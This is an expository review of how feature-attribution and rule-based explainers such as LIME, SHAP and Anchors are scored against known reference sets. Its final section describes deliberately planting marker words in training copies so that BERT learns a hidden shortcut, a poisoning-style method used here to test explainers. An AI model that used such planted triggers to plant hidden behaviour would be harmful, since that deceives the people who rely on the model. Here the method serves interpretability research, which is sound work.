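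The second step is essential because the model may not use the planted input. Other researchers plant words in texts for the same purpose. Even when the model uses the planted input, it may also use others, so the reference set may be incomplete. Researchers can check whether an explanation misses the planted input, but they cannot assume that any other input it names is a false positive.

Removing inputs and watching the output requires no control over the training data. But each removed input has to be replaced with something, often its average value in the dataset. Akhavan Rahnama notes that an input whose value is already average will then seem unimportant, since replacing it changes nothing. For a loan applicant with exactly average income, the reference set would leave out income even if the model used nothing else. Removing one input at a time also fails when either of two inputs is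 enough to produce the same output. The greedy method had similar trouble with decision trees.

An altered case, such as a photograph with a patch missing, may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for it may be erratic. Some researchers therefore retrain the model after removing the input. The altered cases then resemble the training data, but the new model may rely on different inputs from the original. Using removal to judge LIME and SHAP may also be circular, because both methods work by removing inputs and may share the errors of a reference set built the same way.

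Asking people is the least direct method. DFKI, a German AI research center, distinguishes in its catalogue of evaluation methods between reference sets based on how the data were generated and those based on human judgement. It counts a match with human judgement as plausibility. A faithful explanation of the wolf classifier would fail this comparison because it would name the snow.

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, show how much the model can affect an explainer's score. They trained a neural network to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and compared the areas highlighted by Grad-CAM, an explainer for image networks, with areas that radiologists had outlined. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the hit rate was 0.11. They then trained the network further in two ways. Rewarding highlights inside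 the outlines raised the hit rate to 0.58, and rewarding highlights outside them lowered it to 0.03.

The explainer was the same throughout, and the network's ability to recognise atelectasis hardly changed. For an enlarged mediastinum, the central part of the chest, the hit rate rose from 0.36 to 0.93 or fell to 0.00. The original scores therefore don't show that Grad-CAM is a poor explainer. The extra training acted directly on the highlights, so it is unclear whether it changed which parts of the image the networks rely on or only the highlights they produce.

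### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama calls this uncertainty the blame problem. When an explanation scores badly, the explainer, the model or the reference set may be at fault. In the example with inputs A to D, the model is accurate, and the explainer that names C and D is right about the model. That explainer scores zero only because the reference set describes the formula rather than the model.

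Akhavan Rahnama argues that only transparent models avoid the problem, because the reference set then comes from the model being explained. On this view, Parzen's low recall in the LIME test means that Parzen missed inputs the model used. The argument is sound as long as researchers read the model correctly, but even a logistic regression can be read in more than one way. Researchers can rank its inputs by their coefficients alone, or by each coefficient multiplied by the input's value in the case being explained. Akhavan Rahnama prefers the product, because the coefficients are the same for every case. He also concedes that success on transparent models does not show that an explainer will work on the complex models it was designed for.

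High scores have the same problem. An explainer that reflected patterns in the data and ignored the model would name A and B, and would score perfectly against a reference set based on the formula. Comparing several explainers on the same model does not help, because the one that ignored the model would score highest.

A better way to locate the fault is to test the model on cases where the possible reference sets lead to different outputs. If A points to one label and C to the other, the model's output shows which it follows. For the graph networks, one such case is a graph with a ring but enough extra lines to raise the average above 2.08. Such cases need not be artificial. The classifier studied by Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a photograph of a husky in the snow as a wolf.

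## Does even a linear model have one correct list of important inputs?

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, and there are at least two sensible ways to rank its inputs by importance. According to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But an overlap score needs a ranked list, so using a linear model as its own explanation still requires choosing a ranking.

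### Coefficients and contributions

A linear model has the form f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where b is a constant and w₁ to wₙ are the coefficients. If input j rises by one unit, the output changes by wⱼ, whatever the values of the other inputs. The coefficient wⱼ is therefore the gradient with respect to input j, and the inputs with the largest coefficients change the output fastest.

The other ranking starts from the average case. Suppose every input begins at its average value, mⱼ, and SHAP then restores the actual values one at a time. Restoring input j changes only its own term, from wⱼmⱼ to wⱼxⱼ, so the output changes by wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ). This change is the same in every order, so it equals the average over all orders, which SHAP returns as the input's contribution when the inputs are independent. The contributions sum to the difference between the output and its average, as SHAP guarantees.

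Suppose a lender's score is 2 × income + 1 × savings + 0.5 × years in the current job, with each input in standard units. One applicant has these values:

| Input | Coefficient | Distance from average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Savings | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Years in job | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Ranking the inputs by coefficient gives income, savings, years in job, while ranking them by size of contribution gives savings, years in job, income. An explanation that matched one list exactly would have a rank correlation of −0.5 with the other. The sign for years in job also differs, because its coefficient is positive but its contribution is negative for this applicant, who has fewer years than average.

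Both lists are correct. An applicant who asks why her score is 1.7 above average needs the contributions, which show that her savings are the main reason. If she asks what would raise the score further, she needs the coefficients, which show that a unit of income adds twice as much as a unit of savings.

Each list also depends on a choice made outside the model. Coefficients depend on the units. If the lender recorded income in units a tenth of the size, its coefficient would fall from 2 to 0.2 and income would drop from first place to last, although every applicant's score would stay the same. Contributions don't depend on the units, but they do depend on whom the applicant is compared with. This applicant's savings contribute nothing if the comparison is with people who have the same savings instead of the average applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026)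 argues that attributions have meaning only relative to such assumptions, and that researchers should report the assumptions.

### Correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, SHAP's attributions depend on how it replaces a missing input. For a linear model, SHAP still returns wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ) if it chooses the replacement value without regard to the other inputs, but it can give a different result if it chooses a value that fits them.

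Choosing replacement values to fit the known inputs can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Suppose the output is x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Both inputs have an average of 0 and a current value of 1. If x₂ is revealed first, the expected output rises from 0 to 0.8. If x₂ is revealed second, it adds nothing because x₁ is already known. Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ a credit of 0.4 and x₁ the remaining 0.6.

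Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prefer fitted replacements because ignoring the other inputs overemphasizes the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics. But the algebra is what matters to someone checking which inputs a model uses. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) makes the broader point that even a purely additive model has no unique additive explanation when its components are correlated.

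### What the two lists have in common

LIME and SHAP can produce different lists from the same linear model, even though both fit a linear surrogate to it. LIME can vary each input by small amounts, and the surrogate's coefficient for input j is then the model's own weight, wⱼ. SHAP can be computed by switching each input between its average, mⱼ, and its actual value, xⱼ. The coefficient is then the resulting change in output, wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ). *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same fitting procedure gives LIME, the gradient or SHAP, depending on which altered copies of the input it uses.

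Both lists leave out inputs the model ignores, because an input with a coefficient of zero also has a contribution of zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that LIME also gives such an input no weight when the model is additive. An explanation that names an unused input is therefore wrong by either list. But a contribution of zero doesn't show that the model ignores an input, because an input the model uses also contributes zero when its value equals its average.

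The two readings can also agree. In the test of LIME on book and DVD reviews, restoring a deleted word changes its value from 0 to 1, so its contribution equals its coefficient. The choice matters much more for tabular data, where inputs' distances from their averages vary.

### What OpenXAI's scores measure

The OpenXAI benchmark of Agarwal and colleagues uses the coefficients of logistic regressions as its reference. It tests six explainers and a random one on up to 1,000 cases per dataset. These are the feature agreement scores for HELOC, the home-loan dataset with 23 inputs, and Adult Income, where the model uses 13 inputs to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year:

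| Explainer | HELOC | Adult Income |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.924 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.359 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.363 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.188 |

SHAP seems to do barely better than chance on HELOC, but plain gradients were almost bound to score well. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the probability p with respect to input j is p(1 − p)wⱼ. The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every input, so gradients always rank the inputs in the same order as the coefficients and give them the same signs. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies changes only this common factor. The 0.999 is presumably due to rounding.

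The result for integrated gradients is more surprising, because it should have had the same score as gradient times input. In its usual form, as Sarpong and Commey write it, the method multiplies the average gradient along its path by the input's distance from the baseline. On a logistic regression with a baseline of zero, this gives each input a value of wⱼxⱼ times a common factor, which ranks the inputs exactly as gradient times input does. The scores differed because, as the appendix explains, Agarwal and colleagues ran integrated gradients with the final multiplication switched off, so it returned only the average gradient, which is proportional to the coefficient. With the multiplication switched on, its score on HELOC would have fallen from 1.000 to 0.205.

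Gradient times input also helps to interpret SHAP's score. On these models it gives the exact contributions measured from zero, apart from the common factor. A faultless list of such contributions therefore scores 0.205 on HELOC when compared with the coefficients, and SHAP scores almost the same, 0.195. The two methods both score 0.195 on the benchmark's diabetes data, and on its heart disease data SHAP scores 0.475 and gradient times input 0.472. They differ more on Adult Income, where their rank correlations with the coefficients were 0.319 and 0.215. Still, SHAP's low scores are what one would expect if it were working properly and measuring something other than the coefficients.

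SHAP probably compared each applicant with an imaginary one who had the lowest recorded value on every input, rather than with the average applicant. Agarwal and colleagues rescaled all inputs to run from 0 to 1, and their SHAP software replaces missing inputs with zero by default. On HELOC, SHAP's sign agreement was also 0.195, so every top input it shared with the reference had the same sign as its coefficient. If SHAP had measured from the average, inputs below average would have had the opposite sign to their coefficients.

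LIME's high score also follows from how they ran it. They kept continuous values continuous and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so LIME estimated the gradient. Its small shortfall is probably sampling error.

A second kind of test in the benchmark adds small random changes to the inputs an explanation names and measures how far the probability moves. On HELOC, the average change was 0.076 for LIME and for plain gradients, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random choice. When the typical change is the same size for every input, the inputs with the largest coefficients move the output most, so these results don't independently support the first ranking.

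Agarwal and colleagues say the results show how the benchmark can expose explainers' limitations. For logistic regressions, the results mainly distinguish explainers that return slopes from those that return contributions.

### Is the reference at fault, or the formula?

Rawal and colleagues raise two objections to such benchmarks. First, the coefficients are the same for every case, so the benchmark rewards an explainer for giving every case the same explanation. Second, scores based on ranks ignore how much the coefficients differ. With two inputs, a model with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01 gets the same scores as one with 0.99 and 0.98, although the first hardly uses its second input. They call this "absurd" and mark all six formulas used by Agarwal and colleagues as failing on both counts.

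The first objection concerns the reference list. The formulas can compare any two lists, so one can keep them and use each applicant's contributions as the reference. For the applicant in the example, savings ranks first. Another applicant, who is 1 unit above average in income, 0.2 above in savings and 0.3 below in years in the job, has contributions of 2, 0.2 and −0.15, so income ranks first. Feature agreement with k = 1 would then require different top inputs in the two applicants' explanations.

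A fixed list is also not obviously a mistake. A linear model responds to a change in an input the same way everywhere, so an explanation meant to describe that response should be the same for every case. Rawal and colleagues argue that a score should not always favor an explanation that stays the same when the case changes, because a model may behave differently in different places. This applies to a curved model, where the gradient would vary from case to case, and so would a reference based on it.

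Changing the reference doesn't answer the second objection, which concerns the formula, because ranking contributions discards their sizes just as ranking coefficients does. Using a score that keeps magnitudes answers it. Suppose an explanation gives the two inputs shares of 0.6 and 0.4. It gets a perfect score on every rank-based measure for both models. But if we take the smaller of the explanation's share and the model's share for each input and add the results, the overlap is 0.61 with the first model and 0.90 with the second.

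Rawal and colleagues overstate this objection when they conclude that the formulas cannot distinguish between models. The scores stay the same only if the coefficients keep the same order and signs, so reversing the order changes the scores.

Ignoring small differences can be an advantage, because people usually see explanations as short ranked lists. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) recommends rank correlation for this reason. In the paper's example, the correct values are 0.32, 0.20 and 0.42, and an explanation gives 0.21, 0.30 and 0.12. The explanation reverses the order completely, so the rank correlation is −1, but cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the two lists, is still about 0.8.

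Rawal and colleagues avoid choosing a reference by proposing a measure that asks how well the named inputs predict the model's output.

### Using each case's own terms

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues used the terms wⱼxⱼ of a logistic regression as the reference, which therefore varies from case to case. They applied the explainers to the model's log odds because the log odds are an exact sum of these terms and the probability is not.

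In a linear model trained on the logical AND of two inputs, both coefficients are 0.422, but the inputs can contribute differently in a particular case. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, multiplying each input by its coefficient gives 0.422 and 0, so only the first input contributes. But this depends on measuring from zero. If the four possible cases are equally common, each input averages 0.5, and the contributions measured from the average are 0.211 and −0.211. The second input then matters as much as the first, which seems right, since AND is false in this case only because the second input is 0.

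Subtracting the average from every input and adding the difference to the constant b changes a linear model's terms without changing any output. So the researchers go too far when they describe their terms as the only decomposition the model uses to produce its log odds.

They tested LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces an input's value with its values in other cases and averages the change in output. The average rank correlations with the reference over 20 datasets depended heavily on how they had rescaled the data:

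| Rescaling of numerical inputs | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.55 |
| Range from 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Robust scaling, which limits the effect of outliers | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |

LIME beats SHAP in the first row and clearly loses in the other two. The choice of rescaling barely affected the models' accuracy.

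The definitions cannot account for all of the low scores. The benchmark's diabetes data contain only numerical inputs, so after the first kind of rescaling every input has an average of zero and wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ) equals wⱼxⱼ. An exact SHAP calculation using those averages would match the reference perfectly, but the reported correlation is 0.856. Local permutation importance should return wⱼ(mⱼ − xⱼ), which is the SHAP attribution with the opposite sign. The study ranks inputs by the size of their attributions, ignoring sign, so this method should also match perfectly, but it scored 0.593. Sampling error, the software's choice of replacement values or some other detail must have lowered the scores. The study is good evidence that such details affect the results, but weaker evidence about which explainer is better.

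Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, took more care to make the explainers' outputs comparable. Their models add up separate terms, but the terms can be curved and can involve several inputs. They undid LIME's rescaling and multiplied its coefficients by the input values. SHAP measures contributions from the average, so they added the average of each true term back to SHAP's attributions. They then calculated the cosine distance between each explainer's attributions and the true terms, which is 0 when the two lists have the same proportions.

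On three tabular datasets, SHAP's distance was never above 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On HELOC, SHAP scored 0.003 for a model with smooth curves and 0.001 for an additive neural network, while LIME scored 0.949 and 0.193. In OpenXAI, LIME was close to perfect on the same dataset and SHAP was close to random. The models and formulas also differed, so the reference isn't the only possible cause of the reversal, but the reversal is what we would expect from the two readings.

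This reference has its own bias, which can favor SHAP over LIME. If one term of a model is x², then at x = 3 the term equals 9 and its slope is 6. An explainer that finds the slope exactly gets 6 × 3 = 18 after the conversion, which counts as an error because the reference is 9. LIME can therefore lose points for describing the slope correctly. The correction for SHAP adds the term's average, which is already part of the answer. If a term averages 10 and equals 11 in this case, SHAP only has to find the remaining 1. An attribution of 2 would be twice the correct value, but the correction would turn it into 12, which is close to 11. Subtracting the average from the reference instead would be a stricter test.

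There may also be no single correct way to divide credit for a term that involves several inputs. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Measured from a baseline where both are 0, integrated gradients gives each input half the credit. If only the second input is 0 in the baseline, it gets all the credit. Carmichael and Scheirer avoid dividing such a term by adding up the explainer's attributions for all its inputs and comparing only the total. Even so, in tests on 2,000 artificial models, the explanations tended to get worse as the number of inputs and interactions grew.

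### The case for coefficients

Carmichael and Scheirer call linear coefficients "inappropriate" as a reference for LIME and SHAP. The criticism is fair for SHAP, which doesn't try to estimate those coefficients, but less fair for LIME, whose attributions are coefficients, apart from rescaling.

Coefficients also have an advantage for an auditor. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 1 from the score of anyone in a minority that makes up 5 percent of applicants. The coefficient of group membership is −1 for every applicant. Its contribution is −1 × (1 − 0.05) = −0.95 for members of the minority, but −1 × (0 − 0.05) = 0.05 for everyone else, which the contributions of other inputs will easily exceed. With contributions as the reference, an explanation that left out group membership could therefore get a perfect score for 95 percent of applicants.

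## How is overlap measured when the explanation is a decision rule?

A decision rule gives its inputs no coefficients or contributions, so the inputs can't be ranked. The rule "if income is above 50 and debt is below 10, then approve" names income and debt and treats them as equally important.

Some explainers produce such rules directly. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, searches for conditions under which the model's output nearly always stays the same. LORE, which Guidotti and others introduced the same year, fits a decision tree to the model's outputs on artificial cases close to the one being explained. It then returns the conditions on the branch that the explained case follows.

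### What counts as a match between two rules

Suppose the loan rule above is the whole model, with amounts in thousands of dollars. An explanation can match it in its inputs, in the direction of each condition and in the thresholds:

| Conditions in the explanation | Inputs matched | Directions matched | Thresholds within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 49, debt below 10 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
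| Income above 30, debt below 10 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Income above 50, debt above 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Owns a home | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

If only the names of the inputs count, the top three explanations all get a perfect score, although one of them could lead an applicant to borrow more.

One can also compare the cases the rules cover, by dividing the number that meet both rules by the number that meet at least one. If no applicant earns between 49 and 50, the explanation in the top row covers the same applicants as the model. But the rule "owns a home" also covers the same applicants if the homeowners happen to be the people the model approves. Comparing covered cases is a form of output agreement, so it cannot detect stand-in inputs either.

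teex, a Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, implements a scoring system that Riccardo Guidotti proposed in 2021. It turns each rule into a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every input the rule names, and computes precision, recall and F1 from these lists. A separate score, called complete rule quality, covers the thresholds. It takes the bounds that are finite in both rules and gives the share that differ by no more than a set tolerance.

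Under this definition, the score does not reflect some serious errors. In the third row of the table, the model has an upper bound on debt and the explanation has a lower one. Neither bound is finite in both rules, so only the income threshold is scored, and the explanation gets a perfect 1. The default tolerance is also 0.1 for every input, which is very strict for an age in years and lenient for a proportion. The score is therefore useful only alongside measures of whether the inputs and directions match.

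### A tree's path as the reference

When the model is a decision tree, researchers usually take the inputs on the path from the root to the leaf as the reference set, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they tested LIME on reviews. Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, used the same approach to compare LIME with their own explainer. It fits a decision tree with a separate linear model in each leaf, so it can return both a rule and attributions.

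They trained shallow decision trees on three datasets and counted how many of the path's inputs were in the top half of each explainer's attributions. A random half would contain about half of the path's inputs on average, so the table also gives the scores corrected for chance:

| Dataset | LIME | LIME, corrected | Linear model trees | Linear model trees, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
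| Heart disease | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Lahiri and Edakunni conclude that both explainers are highly faithful on all three datasets. That is a generous reading of the breast cancer scores, which are only about halfway between chance and a perfect score. The test also ignores false positives. The diabetes data have eight inputs, so the top four count as named. If a path used only two inputs, at least two of those four would be wrong, but recall could still be 1.

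Guidotti's 2021 method builds the transparent model for testing. teex's *Generating data with available g.t. decision rule explanations* describes a version that fits a decision tree to artificial data and returns each case's path through the tree as the correct rule. The reference therefore comes from the model rather than from a formula behind the data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, acknowledge that this approach suits only explainers that work from a model's inputs and outputs, so it cannot test those that need access to the inside of a trained network.

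An explanation can also score well by chance here, because the paths can name almost every input. teex's *Evaluation of explanation quality* prints five reference rules for data with five inputs. Three of the rules name four inputs and two name all five. An explanation that always listed all five would use no information about the model, yet it would have a recall of 1, an average precision of 0.88 and an average F1 of 0.93. Tests of this kind need more inputs, or models that use fewer of them.

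### Conditions that make no difference

A path can also include inputs that have no effect on the output. Suppose a tree splits on x₁, then in both branches splits on x₂ and outputs x₂. Every path contains both inputs, but the output never depends on x₁. An explanation that names only x₂ correctly identifies the only input that matters, but its recall against the path is 0.5.

A sensible learning algorithm would probably remove a split that is useless everywhere, but splits that matter only in some cases are much harder to avoid. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give an example from a published tree that predicts re-arrest from prior crimes, age and juvenile record. A 20-year-old with two prior crimes and no juvenile record follows a path that tests all three inputs, but the tree would also predict re-arrest if that person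 had a juvenile record. An explanation that named only prior crimes and age would have a recall of 2/3, although juvenile record could not have changed the output.

To identify such conditions, the researchers use sufficient sets of inputs. A set is sufficient if fixing its inputs at their actual values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other inputs take. In symbols, for a model f and a case v, a set S is sufficient if f(x) = f(v) for every possible x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any input would lose the guarantee. For the 20-year-old, the only minimal sufficient set is prior crimes and age.

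Finding a minimal sufficient set within a path is straightforward. The program starts with all the inputs on the path fixed, then frees one to take any value. If the case can now reach a leaf with a different output, the program fixes that input again. Otherwise it leaves the input free. It then repeats the test for each remaining input. For trees from one of the two learning tools that Izza and colleagues tested, removing the redundant conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree. For many other kinds of model, finding such a set is computationally hard.

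Redundant conditions were common. Across 67 datasets, trees built with Interpretable AI, a tool meant to produce readable trees, had at least one redundant condition in an average of 32.1 percent of their paths. For trees built with the older Incremental Tree Induction, the average was 46.9 percent. Even trees optimized to be as small and accurate as possible had redundant conditions. In one such tree for tic-tac-toe positions, a path tested five squares although two were enough to guarantee the output. Some of the path inputs that LIME missed in Lahiri and Edakunni's test may therefore have been irrelevant to the case.

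A better tree cannot always solve the problem. For example, the function "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ" is true if at least one input is true. Any tree that computes it must check the inputs one by one until it finds a true one. If only the last one checked is true, the path contains all m inputs, though that input alone guarantees the output. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), by the same researchers, had already reported that a path can be larger than a minimal sufficient set by any factor.

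One of the most extreme practical examples from Izza and colleagues is a path of length 40 in a deep tree for thyroid data, where the minimal sufficient sets had five or six inputs. They write that redundant features can outnumber the necessary ones by more than seven to one, but this ratio counts conditions, not distinct inputs. The thyroid data have only 21 inputs in their standard form, so the path must test some of them repeatedly, and the ratio for distinct inputs must be much lower.

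### When several sets are sufficient

Replacing the path with a minimal sufficient set removes the redundant inputs, but there may be more than one such set. If a model computes "x₁ or x₂" and both inputs are true, either one is sufficient on its own. The minimal sets are then {x₁} and {x₂}, and an explanation that matches one perfectly has zero overlap with the other.

The path hides this choice because it depends on the order of the splits. A tree that tests x₁ first reaches its output after that one split, so its path is {x₁}. A tree that tests x₂ first has the path {x₂}, even though the two trees give the same output for every case. An explainer that uses only inputs and outputs, such as LIME or Anchors, cannot distinguish the trees, so it cannot score perfectly on both.

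A path is still the right reference for someone who wants to know which inputs the tree tested. If the law forbids a lender to consider marital status, a tree that tests it may break the law even for applicants whose output doesn't depend on it. The minimal sufficient sets are a better reference for finding out what determined the output.

One way to use the minimal sufficient sets is to compare the explanation with each one and keep the best score. This makes it easier to score well by chance. With ten inputs, a random choice of one matches {x₁} 10 percent of the time, but it matches either {x₁} or {x₂} 20 percent of the time. There can be many more than two sets. In a tree for the insurance dataset coil2000, Izza and colleagues found 39 minimal sufficient sets within a single path of length ten, each with between two and four inputs. Combining all the sets into one reference avoids choosing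 among them, but then an explanation that correctly names one sufficient set gets low recall.

A model made of a single rule whose conditions are joined by "and" mostly avoids the difficulty. When a case meets every condition, violating any one of them would change the output, so the inputs in the rule are the only minimal sufficient set. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) uses 1,000 artificial models of this type, with two, four, six or eight conditions on the inputs of a credit dataset. It sorts explanations into those that match the model exactly, those that include redundant conditions and those that miss at least one condition.

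GeneticRule, one of the five algorithms compared, always found the exact rule when there were few conditions, but with eight conditions, 11 percent of its rules missed something. The paper's preferred algorithm did better than two existing methods, Anchors and MinSetCover. Sorting the rules into categories works here because the correct rule is known and unique. The researchers did not know the correct rules for the real classifiers in the same paper, so they had to use different categories.

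### Testing a rule without a reference set

A rule can be checked directly because it also applies to other cases. If the explanation for one applicant is "income above 50 and debt below 10", other applicants who meet those conditions should get the same output. In Anchors, the rule's precision is the share of them who do. Unlike the precision of a named set, it counts cases rather than inputs. Coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions.

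An anchor is a looser version of a sufficient set. A sufficient set guarantees the output whatever values the other inputs take, while an anchor only has to make the output very likely among cases that arise in practice. An anchor's conditions can also allow a range of values for an input instead of fixing it at its exact value.

Rules with high precision often cover few cases. Lahiri and Edakunni compared three explainers on random forests trained on three datasets. Each cell gives the coverage and then the precision:

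| Dataset | Anchors | LORE | Linear model trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.20, 0.96 | 0.48, 0.79 |
| Adult Income | 0.075, 0.97 | 0.25, 0.89 | 0.64, 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.025, 0.90 | 0.48, 0.13 | 0.45, 0.76 |

The figures for linear model trees are not quite comparable with the others, because Anchors and LORE predict the same output for everyone a rule covers, while Lahiri and Edakunni let the linear model inside each region predict each case separately. They also describe LORE as lying between the other two methods, which is wrong for COMPAS, where LORE had the highest coverage and by far the lowest precision. Its precision of 0.13 is so low that the set-up may have been faulty.

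*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) generalizes this kind of test to other explanations. It defines two measures for a case x, consistency and sufficiency. Both are the probability that another case, x′, has the same output as x. For consistency, x′ comes from the cases that received the same explanation as x. For sufficiency, it comes from all the cases to which that explanation applies, including those that received a different one. Averaging either measure over all cases gives a score for the explainer. For Anchors, sufficiency is the same as average precision.

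In one of their examples, a model predicts that a 38-year-old man in farming or fishing earns at most $50,000 a year. The researchers ran Anchors twice, requiring a precision of 0.5 and then 0.95. With the lower requirement, 2,364 people in the test data received the same rule as he did, and all had the same output, so consistency was 1. The rule's conditions held for 7,438 people, and 7,049 of them had that output, so sufficiency was 0.95. With the higher requirement, sufficiency rose to 0.98, but the resulting rule applied to only 1,690 people.

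The stricter rule had conditions on education, capital gains and a survey weight, a number statisticians attach to each record to make the sample representative. The rule's sufficiency of 0.98 doesn't show that the model uses the survey weight, because adding an irrelevant condition to a rule reduces the number of people it covers but leaves its sufficiency roughly unchanged. Sufficiency therefore does little to detect false positives. It is better at detecting false negatives, because a rule that leaves out an important input usually covers some cases with a different output.

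Dasgupta and colleagues also tested four ways of highlighting words for a linear model that classified movie reviews as positive or negative. A highlighted word works like a rule that applies to every review containing it.

| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| The words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
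| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The top three are in the expected order, but the zeros result from how the researchers estimated the scores. Highlighting the whole review has perfect consistency and sufficiency by definition. It scored zero because no two reviews were identical, and the estimator assigns zero to any explanation that applies to only one case in the sample. This also lowers the other scores. With two labels that are about equally common, even a meaningless rule should have a consistency of around 0.5, so the 0.37 for the first word partly reflects explanations that occurred only once.

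More varied explanations therefore require more test cases. When the researchers used each decision tree as its own explanation, the true score was always 1. The estimate was accurate with very few cases for a tree with 64 leaves, but it took 4,300 cases to reach even 0.9 for a tree with 2,048 leaves.

Explanations that name the wrong inputs can also be perfectly consistent. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent because its attributions sum to the model's output minus a constant, so two cases with identical attributions must have identical outputs. The proof uses only this sum, so it would also apply to an explainer that always assigned the whole amount to the first column of the table, whether or not the model used that column.

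Sufficiency has a similar weakness when inputs are correlated. For the lender whose model uses only income, and whose records contain no rich tenants or poor homeowners, the rule "owns a home" has a sufficiency of 1 but no overlap with the model's inputs. Fixing home ownership and drawing income independently would expose the error, because the model would reject homeowners assigned a low income. A change in the population would also expose it. If poor homeowners begin to apply, the rule's sufficiency will fall, although neither the rule nor the model has changed. Dasgupta and colleagues stress that their measures depend on the data. When they split the Adult Income data into two differently composed groups, Anchors had the highest consistency in one and SHAP in the other.

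## How is overlap measured for words in a text?

A language model receives a text as a list of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, "unwatchable" might be split into "un", "watch" and "able". An explainer gives each token an attribution. Because people think in words, researchers usually combine the pieces into words before comparing the named set with the reference set.

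When a word is split into several tokens, its attribution can be calculated by adding up the tokens' attributions or taking the largest. Suppose each of the three tokens in "unwatchable" has an attribution of 0.2 and the single token "dull" has 0.4. Adding ranks "unwatchable" first with 0.6, while taking the largest ranks "dull" first. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tried both methods and found that the choice made only a small difference, which varied between explainers. Explainers can also differ in which token of a word gets the highest attribution. In words with several tokens, its average position was 1.51 for integrated gradients and 1.60 for LIME, so comparing individual tokens can show a disagreement that disappears when whole words are compared.

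The choice of k also depends on the unit. If the only important word is split into three tokens and k is 1, an explanation can include at most a third of the reference set. The problem is worse when some explanations name single tokens and others name pairs of phrases. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) therefore gives every explanation the same number of distinct tokens before comparing them.

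Gradient methods need one more step because the gradient for a token is a list of numbers, which the explainer has to reduce to a single number. The explainer can use the list's overall size (the square root of the sum of squares) or its average. For a gradient of 3 and −3, the size is about 4.24 but the average is 0.

### Planting a word that fixes the label

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four explainers on BERT, a widely used neural network for text, with one short film review as input. One explainer gave the word "eastwood" the highest attribution in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling one. Nobody knew how much BERT relied on that word, so the researchers planted words whose importance they could check.

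They invented a marker word for each of two labels. They then copied some texts from an existing dataset, inserted a marker at a random position in each copy, and set the copy's label to match the marker, regardless of its content. Adding these copies made the dataset 20 percent larger. The markers don't occur in real texts, so nothing in the original data contradicted the rule that the marker determines the label.

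The researchers trained one model on the enlarged dataset and another of the same design on the original, then tested both on new texts that all contained markers. The first kind of model was right at least 99.7 percent of the time, and the second 50 percent. The rest of the text therefore gave no clue to the label, so the first model must have used the markers. After this check, the researchers ran the explainers and scored them by precision at k, where k is the number of planted words.

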